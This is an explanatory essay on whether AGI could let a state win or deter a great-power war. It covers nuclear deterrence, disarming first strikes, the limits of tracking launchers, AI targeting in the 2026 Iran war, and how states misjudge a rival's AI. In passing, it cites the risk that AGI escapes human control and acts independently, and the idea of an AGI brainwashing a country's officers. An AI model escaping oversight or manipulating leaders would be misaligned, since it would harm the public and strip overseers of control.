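# Using AGI to win or to prevent a great-power war, and the danger of underestimating a rival's AI

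## What AGI, great-power war and deterrence mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people. Armies could use it to design weapons faster and to find weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks. A government that believes it leads in AI could use that lead to defeat a rival great power in war, or to coerce it with threats that the rival can no longer answer. It could also use the lead to make war less likely, for instance by strengthening its defences until an attack looks pointless. The rival can learn little about which it intends from outward signs, because the same data centres and models would serve all of these purposes.

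A great-power war is a war between the world's strongest states. Most writers on AGI have in mind the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. American politicians have mostly talked about winning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. They doubt that China is yet bent on racing to superintelligence. In his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, raises the possibility that Beijing would be content to let the Americans arrive first, collect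 the results by espionage and put them to better use. Washington does not have to race to win either. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises it to make avoiding strategic disaster its first priority, whatever course the technology takes. A government may therefore see a race where its rival is not running one, or misjudge what its rival would do with a victory.

### AGI and superintelligence

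Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues distinguish it from AGI and think it may follow soon after. Other writers merge the two. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, define AGI as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks". They say nobody may ever know exactly when a company has reached it.

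Part of the confusion about AGI comes from treating generality and intelligence as one scale. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the two vary independently. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, emphasizes generality and so dates AGI to the arrival of language models. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, expects a truly intelligent machine to learn from far less material than the whole internet, and today's systems fall short of that standard.

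The argument became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" but admitted that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". The term once had legal significance in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman now described it as a "mission concept". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and researchers have no generally accepted test.

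For questions of war, whether a system is called AGI matters less than what it can do. Participants in a discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) thought benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate a large part of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or change military outcomes. That seems right, because a defence ministry can learn very little from a model's high score in mathematics about whether the same model could help find a submarine.

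Definitions still do a good deal of hidden work in the debate. The editors of the RAND collection let each contributor choose one, and the choices go some way towards explaining the conclusions:

- Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, means by AGI an engine of prediction and planning that could model a crisis and warn leaders where their moves might lead. She puts it 15 to 30 years off. On this definition AGI is a tool for avoiding war, and the danger lies in the long, murky period before it arrives.
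- Mueller requires that the system can improve itself without human help, the ability from which enthusiasts derive explosive growth and transformed armies. His chapter is accordingly about how to stop states from attacking one another's AI projects.
- James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on the causes of war, uses the word for everything from current machine learning to superintelligence, because people have made revolutionary claims about all of it. He asks what even the strongest such system could not do.
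- Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, avoids the term. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he fears what companies and states will skip in the rush.

Kreps wants development to be fast and open, while Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. They disagree about the world, but they also have different systems in mind. Kreps is thinking of AI that forecasts crises, and Brundage of AI that can write malware or help design a pathogen.

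People disagree just as sharply about how fast AI will progress. As Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes the two views, *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, and will transform the world within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts gradual gains, year on year. The pace of progress strongly affects the first-mover advantage, the benefit a state gets from reaching a technology before its rival. A lead of a few months could grow into an enormous one if *AI 2027* is right, but may be worth little if progress is gradual.

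### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems now do frontier work in several sciences. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model sold in two forms, Fable for everyone and Mythos for organisations the company has vetted for work in cybersecurity and biomedicine. In testing before its November release, the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. It also converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours. According to AGI Society, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning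 between steps. It did less well on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, scoring 57.9%.

These systems can also carry out long tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, had a 50% chance of finishing a software task that would take a person about 12 hours.

The leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are American. The main Chinese developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Lambert (2026) lists all four in *Open Language Models* as makers of open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The capability gap is how far one side's AI is ahead of the other's, measured in months or by performance on a stated task. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on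 December 3.

However, a country may also have models that it has not published. AGI Society reports that within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proof, and that the company had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Even thorough testing of Astra would therefore not have shown a foreign government what OpenAI's most capable model could do.

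### Deterrence between nuclear powers

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by convincing it that the action would fail or would bring it too much harm. Deterrence by denial convinces the rival that the action would fail. A state might, for example, spread its AI work over many well-protected data centres so that no missile strike could halt it. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return. An enemy that could easily destroy American data centres may hold back because the United States could retaliate with conventional or nuclear forces. Mueller notes that a state pays for denial in advance, and that an attacker can look for whatever the state left unprotected. Punishment costs less where the forces already exist, but the attacker has to believe the threat and expect the victim to learn who was responsible, which makes quiet sabotage hard to deter this way.

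Mueller adds that reassurance can prevent a war, just as threats can, because a government chooses between attacking and living with its current situation. Japan's leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because they thought the alternative was worse, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling much the same if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

Between nuclear powers, deterrence by punishment depends on a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. The usual example is a missile submarine that the enemy cannot find. Such forces must be able to survive a disarming, or "splendid", first strike, which aims to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. The most disputed military question about AGI is whether AI could make such a first strike work.

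When both sides have a secure second strike, they live in mutual vulnerability, and neither can protect its cities by winning on the battlefield. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, holds that nuclear weapons changed war more by letting a state destroy an enemy's cities without first beating its army than by the size of their explosions. His example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, a determined great power could have overrun a state like that unless another great power protected it, but North Korea's nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.

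War between nuclear powers remains possible on this account, but it takes a different form. Fearon compares the older kind of war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win, and the nuclear kind to an auction in which each side bids with its willingness to risk nuclear escalation. A side that is losing on the ground can still raise its bid, so how much each government cares about the outcome matters at least as much as the strength of its army. Using AGI to "defeat" a nuclear rival would therefore have to mean either removing the rival's ability to retaliate or seeking only gains that the rival would not risk nuclear war to prevent.

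The security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Suppose a government moves its best AI researchers into a guarded compound to keep spies out. Its rival takes this for a secret weapons project and starts its own. Kreps argues that AI makes the dilemma worse than nuclear weapons did, because outsiders can count missiles but struggle to judge progress in AI, which depends on datasets, private code and computing clusters that look the same whatever they are for.

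Fear of this kind can lead a state to strike first, for either of two reasons. A state makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to be stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, years before Iraq could have had a bomb. It makes a preemptive attack because it believes its rival is about to strike. The usual textbook example is Israel's attack on Egypt's airfields in June 1967. Preemptive war may be lawful, but preventive war usually is not. Writers on AI do not always observe this distinction. Brundage writes of "preemptive war" when he means an attack to stop a rival from acquiring a dangerous AI capability, which is preventive in the sense given here. But if AI can change the balance of power within weeks or months, as he worries it can, the two kinds of attack become more alike, because the rival could soon be stronger.

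### What AGI can do, and what leaders believe

In a RAND paper of February 2025, Mitre and Predd listed five problems that AGI poses for national security. Mitre explained them to a Senate subcommittee a month later in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). AGI might suddenly yield a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the victim could not retaliate in kind. It might shift the balance of power towards the states that adopt it best, which may not include the state that invents it. It might help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction. It might escape human control and act as an independent force. The pursuit of AGI might itself cause instability, as nations and companies race for dominance and misjudge one another. Mitre warned in a later talk, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National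 Security Problems* (2025), that progress on one problem can worsen another. For example, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first would add to the instability.

Fearon thinks a wonder weapon and a shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or an attack. He would spend more effort on the spread of dangerous weapons to amateurs and, to some extent, on instability. Instability depends on what governments think as well as what machines can do, and Mitre told the senators that perceptions of AGI could become "as critical as the technology itself". We therefore need to distinguish what AGI could really do in a war from what leaders believe it could do and from what they believe about the rival's AI.

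What AGI could do depends on physics, engineering and computation. Fearon's chapter is mostly about what AGI could do, and whether he is right about submarines and missile defence doesn't depend on what anyone in Washington or Beijing believes.

Leaders' beliefs about what AGI could do depend on psychology and politics, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. Brundage warns that a government may feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. The belief would have this effect even if neutralising the deterrent were impossible. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are also likely to make the opposite error and dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make preventive war less likely, but it would also leave policymakers careless about losing control of the technology.

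A leader could fully understand how AGI changes warfare and still be wrong about how close a rival is to having it. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes, and that existing measures of its capabilities are often inaccurate. Two governments may therefore go to war, each expecting to do well, and one may not know that the other has already broken into its networks.

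The two kinds of belief also interact. A leader who thinks AGI is overrated will not care much whether the rival has it, but one who thinks it is decisive may act on her estimate of the rival's progress. If she thinks the rival is close to AGI, she may want to attack before it gets there. If she thinks the rival is years behind, she may make demands that only a hopelessly outmatched state would accept, and realize too late that she underestimated it.

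## Could AGI win a war against a nuclear-armed rival?

To defeat a nuclear-armed state outright, an attacker has to stop it from retaliating. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described the three ways to do this in a 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, alongside Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. The attacker can destroy the rival's nuclear weapons before they launch, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival fires. As far as anyone outside government can tell, no country could stop Russia or the United States from retaliating today. A lead in AGI would be worth far more if it made that possible.

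### The case that it could

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, believes that superintelligence would be enough to defeat a nuclear-armed rival. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War as his model. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had had plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed its army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the difference to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, made up of guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked through darkness and dust.

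In his view, superintelligence could open a gap of that size very quickly. Billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human ones, would work on weapons day and night and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A state that had superintelligence one to three years before its rival might then have the same advantage the coalition had over Iraq. If AI systems improved themselves fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

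Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would extend to nuclear forces. Better sensors would locate mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science, or how much friction would slow this down, but he expects armies without superintelligence to be hopelessly outclassed within years.

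The Gulf War supports only part of this argument. A better-equipped army can crush a large one with few losses of its own, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition could win without destroying every Iraqi tank. The coalition did much worse at the task most like a disarming first strike. Its aircraft spent weeks hunting the trucks from which Iraq fired Scud missiles, and the US Air Force's own survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed a single one.

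*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage that Aschenbrenner treats as one. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's critical infrastructure all at once, or with a new generation of drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise the deterrents themselves, perhaps by making submarines detectable, pinpointing every mobile launcher, or building a missile defence that nothing could get through. The paper compares a state with such a monopoly to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It says that AI could produce weapons like these but offers little on how.

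Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, gives the most detailed account of how AGI might win such a war. He argues that nuclear forces have been safe more because defeating them was too expensive than because it was physically impossible. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the faint wake that a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could find even a stationary submarine, down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down missiles that survived the first strike. Very accurate warheads could be small enough to kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which Pimpale fears would weaken the taboo on using them. A country would need all of these at once, and none has been able to afford that.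 He thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and building such hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

His argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, a Cold War measure of how much one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other side adds. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The missile's owner can then bankrupt the defender by building more. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would gain the advantage, and its rival could no longer restore deterrence by building more missiles.

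Pimpale's own figures make this reversal look harder than he suggests. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration takes another 21% or 22%. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies' costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of their present level, a twofold or threefold reduction. Cheaper components would help. A satellite's star tracker, which tells it which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But the interceptor in his example becomes a hundred times cheaper, while he forecasts only a tenfold fall. He also holds the rival's costs constant. A rival whose models were a few months behind, as Raschka estimates China's best open-weight model to be, would also make its missiles and decoys more cheaply.

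### Fearon's reply

James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the most systematic answer to these claims. He complains that arguments about AGI can turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If people may assume that AGI can do anything physics allows, they can always invent a threat that no policy could meet. Racing to acquire such powers would also make little sense, since nobody could safely trust their own government with them.

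Fearon looks for limits instead, starting with the scale of a disarming first strike. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines at sea, launchers on the road, bombers in the air or in hiding, and buried stores of spare weapons, all at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them against the real target. Air traffic control is also enormously complicated, but controllers run it every day and learn from its faults, whereas a disarming strike would happen only once. AGI could simulate the strike, perhaps very well, but the simulation would depend on assumptions about the enemy's forces, and the attacker would have no reliable way to tell whether its forecast was accurate. Winter-Levy similarly argues that an attacker cannot test malware on the enemy's real nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a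 war.

The defender can make the attacker's task harder at modest cost. Lalwani suggests hanging nets over roads and building dummy launchers that drive about like real ones. A navy could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. These measures are crude, and a country could adopt them without advanced AI. Decoys could also shift Pimpale's cost-exchange ratio in the defender's favor, because a convincing one may cost far less than the weapon the attacker uses on it.

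Randomness also makes military actions harder for an enemy's AGI to predict. Fearon imagines a general who chooses between several plans of attack by tossing a coin in a closed room. The enemy's AGI doesn't have the measurements it would need to predict the toss, though an all-knowing observer could in principle do so from the laws of motion. A launcher crew could pick each night's hiding place the same way, and a manoeuvring missile could change course at random on its way to the target.

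To guard against hacking, Fearon recommends stricter air gaps, which physically separate a computer system from outside networks, and printed tables of random codes for messages that must still travel by radio. Air gaps can fail, as when Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on memory sticks. Winter-Levy thinks cyber operations are the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. However, cutting communications would usually only give the attacker more time, and the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders.

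Even if AGI delivered a perfect missile defence, a rival could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. It could smuggle in small nuclear devices, much as drug smugglers get large cargoes into countries that try hard to keep them out. It could also release underwater drones near a port. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. If submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the nuclear powers could keep their missile submarines in lakes. Fearon relays a suggestion that they use Lakes Superior, Baikal and Qinghai.

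Winter-Levy concedes that a few imaginable AGI capabilities would defeat these defences. An AGI that could brainwash a country's officers or leaders would get round any air gap, though nuclear weapons might then be a lesser concern. He also accepts that AGI could weaken second-strike forces as states deploy them today, and that fixes such as hiding bombs in the other side's harbours would bring their own dangers. He worries especially about accidents, since launchers that drive faster crash more often, and a government that fears for its communications may let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire.

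If retaliation remains possible, war between nuclear powers is still a contest over which side will run greater risks. Fearon concludes that economic growth and better armies from AGI would therefore help a state much less than they would in a contest of strength. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on anything the Russians care about enough. AGI might add new ways of hurting a distant population, but nuclear powers can already do that to one another.

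The stronger side still has one way to gain in the auction. If AGI let it expect to lose two cities in a nuclear exchange while its rival lost everything, it might bid higher than before. Its advantage therefore depends largely on how close a disarming strike could come to destroying all of the rival's nuclear weapons.

### Can a computer find every launcher?

American officers have long expected to be able to see everything on the battlefield. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that such hopes keep failing for reasons that better computers will not remove. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) reviews his argument and explains its two parts.

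One problem is bad information, because sensors fail and enemies plant false reports. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs some theory of which ones are unreliable, and collecting more reports of the same doubtful quality won't provide one. Even a very clever AI system could fire its missiles at an empty forest if it trusted the wrong satellite images.

The other part comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. An attacker has to combine data from radar, sonar, photographs and intercepted signals into a single picture of where the enemy's weapons are. Many different pictures will fit the same data. More sensors rule some of them out, but the computer must also reconcile every new reading with all the others, and Lin reports Geist's view that this work grows faster than anyone can add computing power. A calculation that would take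 a billion years can't help an attacker find a missile truck before it moves. Fearon notes that even quantum computers may not solve this problem.

This would nearly prove that disarming strikes are impossible, but Lin points out two gaps. The mathematical result covers only the worst cases, and the situations commanders actually meet may be much easier. A computer can also often find a nearly correct answer with far less work than a perfect one, if its designers made sound assumptions about the problem. Winter-Levy, who is himself sceptical of disarming strikes, said he did not know whether he would go as far as Geist.

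Both gaps in Geist's argument seem narrower for a nuclear attack than for an ordinary battle. An enemy who knows which patterns confuse a tracking system will try to produce them, so hard cases should turn up more often than they would by chance. An approximate picture may be excellent for hitting most of a tank division, but it is much less useful to an attacker who must hit every launcher. Geist's argument is best read as a strong reason for doubt, and it gets stronger the longer the defender has to prepare.

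AI can also help the defender prepare. A country knows its own forces better than its enemy does, and Lin notes that it can test its decoys and jamming against simulated attacks, while the attacker has to guess at them. Karadeniz (2025), in another review of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, highlights Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", AI systems for deceiving an opponent. Hendrycks and colleagues list these machines among the superweapons that might upset deterrence. An attacker could upset deterrence by using them to mask its preparations, but a state trying to hide its launchers has at least as much use for them.

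### A worked example with 200 launchers

Suppose a country has 200 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, which would be extraordinarily hard to achieve against trucks that move and hide. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13%. On average two launchers survive, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that three or more do. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99.9% raises the chance of destroying them all to 82%. To be 99% sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker would have to miss no more than about once in 20,000 attempts.

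Failures in war are seldom independent, however. One false assumption, jammed satellite or software fault could spoil the attack on many launchers at once. This correlation can make complete success more likely. In the extreme case, the attack has a 99% chance of destroying all 200 launchers and a 1% chance of destroying none. Each launcher still has a 0.99 chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still two.

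The attacker is more likely to have estimated its 0.99 on the assumption that the plan works as designed. Add a 10% risk that the rival gets warning and scatters its launchers, so that the attacker destroys each one with a probability of only one half:

| Probability of destroying each launcher if the plan works | Risk that the rival gets warning | Chance that none survives | Average number surviving |
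|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | none | 13% | 2 |
| 0.999 | none | 82% | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 10% | 12% | 12 |
| 0.999 | 10% | 74% | 10 |

Better targeting now does little to reduce the average number of survivors, because almost all of them come from the one time in ten that the plan leaks. An attacker with superb AI would need to know how likely a leak was, and could not find out by testing.

By the same arithmetic, the case for a disarming strike is strongest when it is combined with missile defence. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and a defence stops nine out of ten, a strike with a 0.99 probability of destroying each launcher does as well as one with a probability of 0.999 and no defence. The strike also helps the defence, which copes much better with a few missiles than with a full salvo. Lalwani said a defence must track missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound and hit them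 within about 30 minutes, and that American defences would probably stop a single missile today but would do far worse against a barrage. Pimpale therefore has good reason to combine the strike and the defence instead of relying on either to be perfect. But the strike must also deal with submarines, and according to Winter-Levy, a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Strategists disagree about how much an imperfect strike would be worth. Most academic specialists think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would gain the United States very little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate it. Those who favour "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that the ability to limit damage makes American threats more believable. Calculation cannot settle the disagreement, because the value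 of such a strike depends on what a leader would accept and for what stakes. Fearon doubts that many leaders would ever calmly choose such a gamble. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

### How long a lead would have to last

Nearly all the countermeasures take time. A country cannot build new submarines in a month, and even dummy launchers need a factory and a budget. Winter-Levy therefore compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage comes faster, there is a dangerous period before the threatened state catches up. This has happened before. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic.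 The Soviet navy was slow to adapt, though the Americans never had enough of an advantage for a disarming strike.

Some breakthroughs would give the rival more warning than others. Filling the ocean with sensors or putting thousands of interceptors into orbit would take years, and other governments could watch it happen. Software that got more out of existing satellite images would give no such warning. Mobile launchers look more exposed to a surprise of this kind than submarines do, because finding submarines would require sensors that nobody has yet deployed. Intelligence agencies already hold more images and signals than their analysts can go through, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so the training data exists. AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and an attacker willing to use nuclear weapons could then bombard all of it.

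Even then, somebody would have to act on the discovery. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. He might well doubt it, and he could not check without attacking. The United States was the only nuclear power for several years after 1945 and did not use its weapons to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy and Lalwani nonetheless accept that their conclusions might not hold if AI went from human level to far beyond it in weeks or months. They disagree with Aschenbrenner more about the speed of AI progress than about submarines or missile defence. The case for a disarming strike looks weak if the rival has several years to respond, but it is harder to dismiss if the rival has only months and a small force that relies on truck-mounted missiles.

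### War below the nuclear threshold

Nuclear powers also have disputes over which neither would risk a nuclear attack. Fearon expects AGI to matter more in these disputes, and compares it to the drones that helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine slow the Russian advance. The first state to use AGI well on the battlefield might seize or keep disputed territory before its rival caught up.

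The most obvious use of AGI in war is targeting. In a war over Taiwan, China might use AGI to guide a missile attack on American bases and ships in the first hours. Those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and better targeting would make them more so. Fearon proposes spreading out, moving and hiding conventional missiles, much as states do with nuclear ones, but he admits that timing matters, because the defender might not finish before the attack.

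Weisiger (2025) argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI's cleverness would help less than one might think. Competent opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would sometimes lose. Germany's seemingly brilliant conquest of France in 1940 depended on the French and British being slow to spot the main attack. If they had been quicker, they could have cut the German army off. AGI might have found the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed. Weisiger also expects the first military AGIs to have blind spots that enemies would learn to exploit.

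Speed might matter more, since swarms of drones could overwhelm a local defence before people could react. In Ukraine, though, both sides have answered drones with jamming and plain netting. Modern armies have so much firepower that no weapon lasts long near the front, and Weisiger concludes that an army built around AGI would constantly need new machines. How fast factories could replace them would limit what the army could do.

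Cyber operations could either discourage war or help one side win it. If both sides have broken into each other's networks, neither can be sure that its radios or missiles will work when needed. Fearon thinks this could mildly favor peace, because it makes starting any complicated operation riskier. But if one side could find every flaw in its own systems and also disable the enemy's, its army would have a large advantage, at least for a while. Experience so far suggests caution about how much cyberattacks can achieve. Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but has not brought Ukrainian society to a halt.

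The country with the best ideas for new weapons must still build them in quantity and teach soldiers to use them. A drone swarm, for example, needs factories, suppliers and thousands of small decisions on which officials and companies disagree. Fearon suspects that the greatest military gains from AGI will go to the country that uses it to transform its arms industry, which is as much a political achievement as a technical one. Aschenbrenner argues that robots would do the work, so the leading economy could grow by tens of percent a year and produce billions of drones. But people would have to build the first robots and power stations, so the country with the best AI models may not be the one that can produce weapons fastest. Aschenbrenner himself points out that over a decade China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

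Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defence once more than one side has it. Better sensors and more accurate fire would make it deadlier for attacking troops to cross the ground they want to take, and smarter mines would also help the defender. Weisiger agrees that well-supplied defensive positions would become even harder to break. This argument is persuasive for armies fighting over land, and more so for an army that has to cross a sea. It is less persuasive for airfields, ports and large ships, which are hard to hide and which a surprise attack could destroy in an afternoon. AGI could therefore make Taiwan harder to invade but a first strike on American bases more tempting.

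### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, offers some evidence of what AI targeting can do. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and 13,000 within a month. The American military said that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped it sift huge amounts of data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026).

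Most of Iran's missile force survived nonetheless. A US official quoted in May by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that Iran still had about 75% of its mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles. It had reopened almost all of its underground stores, repaired damaged missiles and finished some new ones. The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* reports that Iran had regained the use of 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Sources told KQ2, an American television station, that Iranian crews moved their launchers after firing, which made them hard to track.

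The bombing greatly reduced Iran's ability to fire missiles and drones. Politis' *Despite Heavy Strikes, Iran Retains Significant Military Capability* cites a Pentagon figure that launches had fallen by around 90% since the start of the war. That is a considerable success for a conventional campaign, but it did not bring victory. O'Connor writes that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the strait was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

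Faster targeting also did not correct bad information. A strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children, and press reports blamed outdated intelligence as well as too much reliance on AI. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) describes the doubts the strike raised about the military's plans for AI targeting. AI's role is still disputed, but if the intelligence was out of date, faster targeting would only have meant acting on it sooner.

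Iran is a poor guide to how a war with China would go. It had no nuclear weapons to escalate with and could not threaten American cities. China could jam or shoot down the satellites that supply targeting data and strike the bombers' bases. The Americans and Israelis also had weeks to go back to a tunnel they had missed, while a disarming strike would have given them only minutes.

In other respects, the war may understate what AGI could do. Maven in 2026 fell well short of AGI, and conventional bombs often buried launchers that Iran later dug out, whereas nuclear warheads might have destroyed them. The survival of Iran's launchers therefore doesn't prove that Chinese or Russian ones would survive a much more capable attacker. But the war does show that an attack on a nuclear-armed rival would have to meet a much higher standard of success. A 90% fall in launches reduces the danger to a navy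 under conventional fire, but if the remaining 10% of missiles carried nuclear warheads, they could destroy many cities.

Even counting the surviving launchers was difficult. Five weeks into the war, Israel Hayom (2026) reported that American intelligence thought about 50% of Iran's launchers were still intact, while Israel's military thought only 20% to 25% were operational. The Americans were counting launchers trapped underground and the Israelis were not. These close allies disagreed by a factor of two even while bombing the same country, and anyone planning a disarming strike would need to know the number of launchers before attacking.

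## How states estimate a rival's AI, and how they get it wrong

Intelligence agencies can photograph a rival's missile launchers by satellite, but they have to judge its AI from indirect signs, such as its chips, power supplies and data centres, the models its companies publish and the people those companies hire. They know much less about the models that laboratories keep private, the algorithms behind those models, and how much the rival's armed forces use AI. They may not even know that the rival has stolen one of their own country's models.

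### What an outsider can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite pictures and public documents that a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI computers, which makes it one of the largest in China. Yet its computing capacity was only about 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. An observer who compared only the electricity supplies would have overrated the Chinese site, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's.

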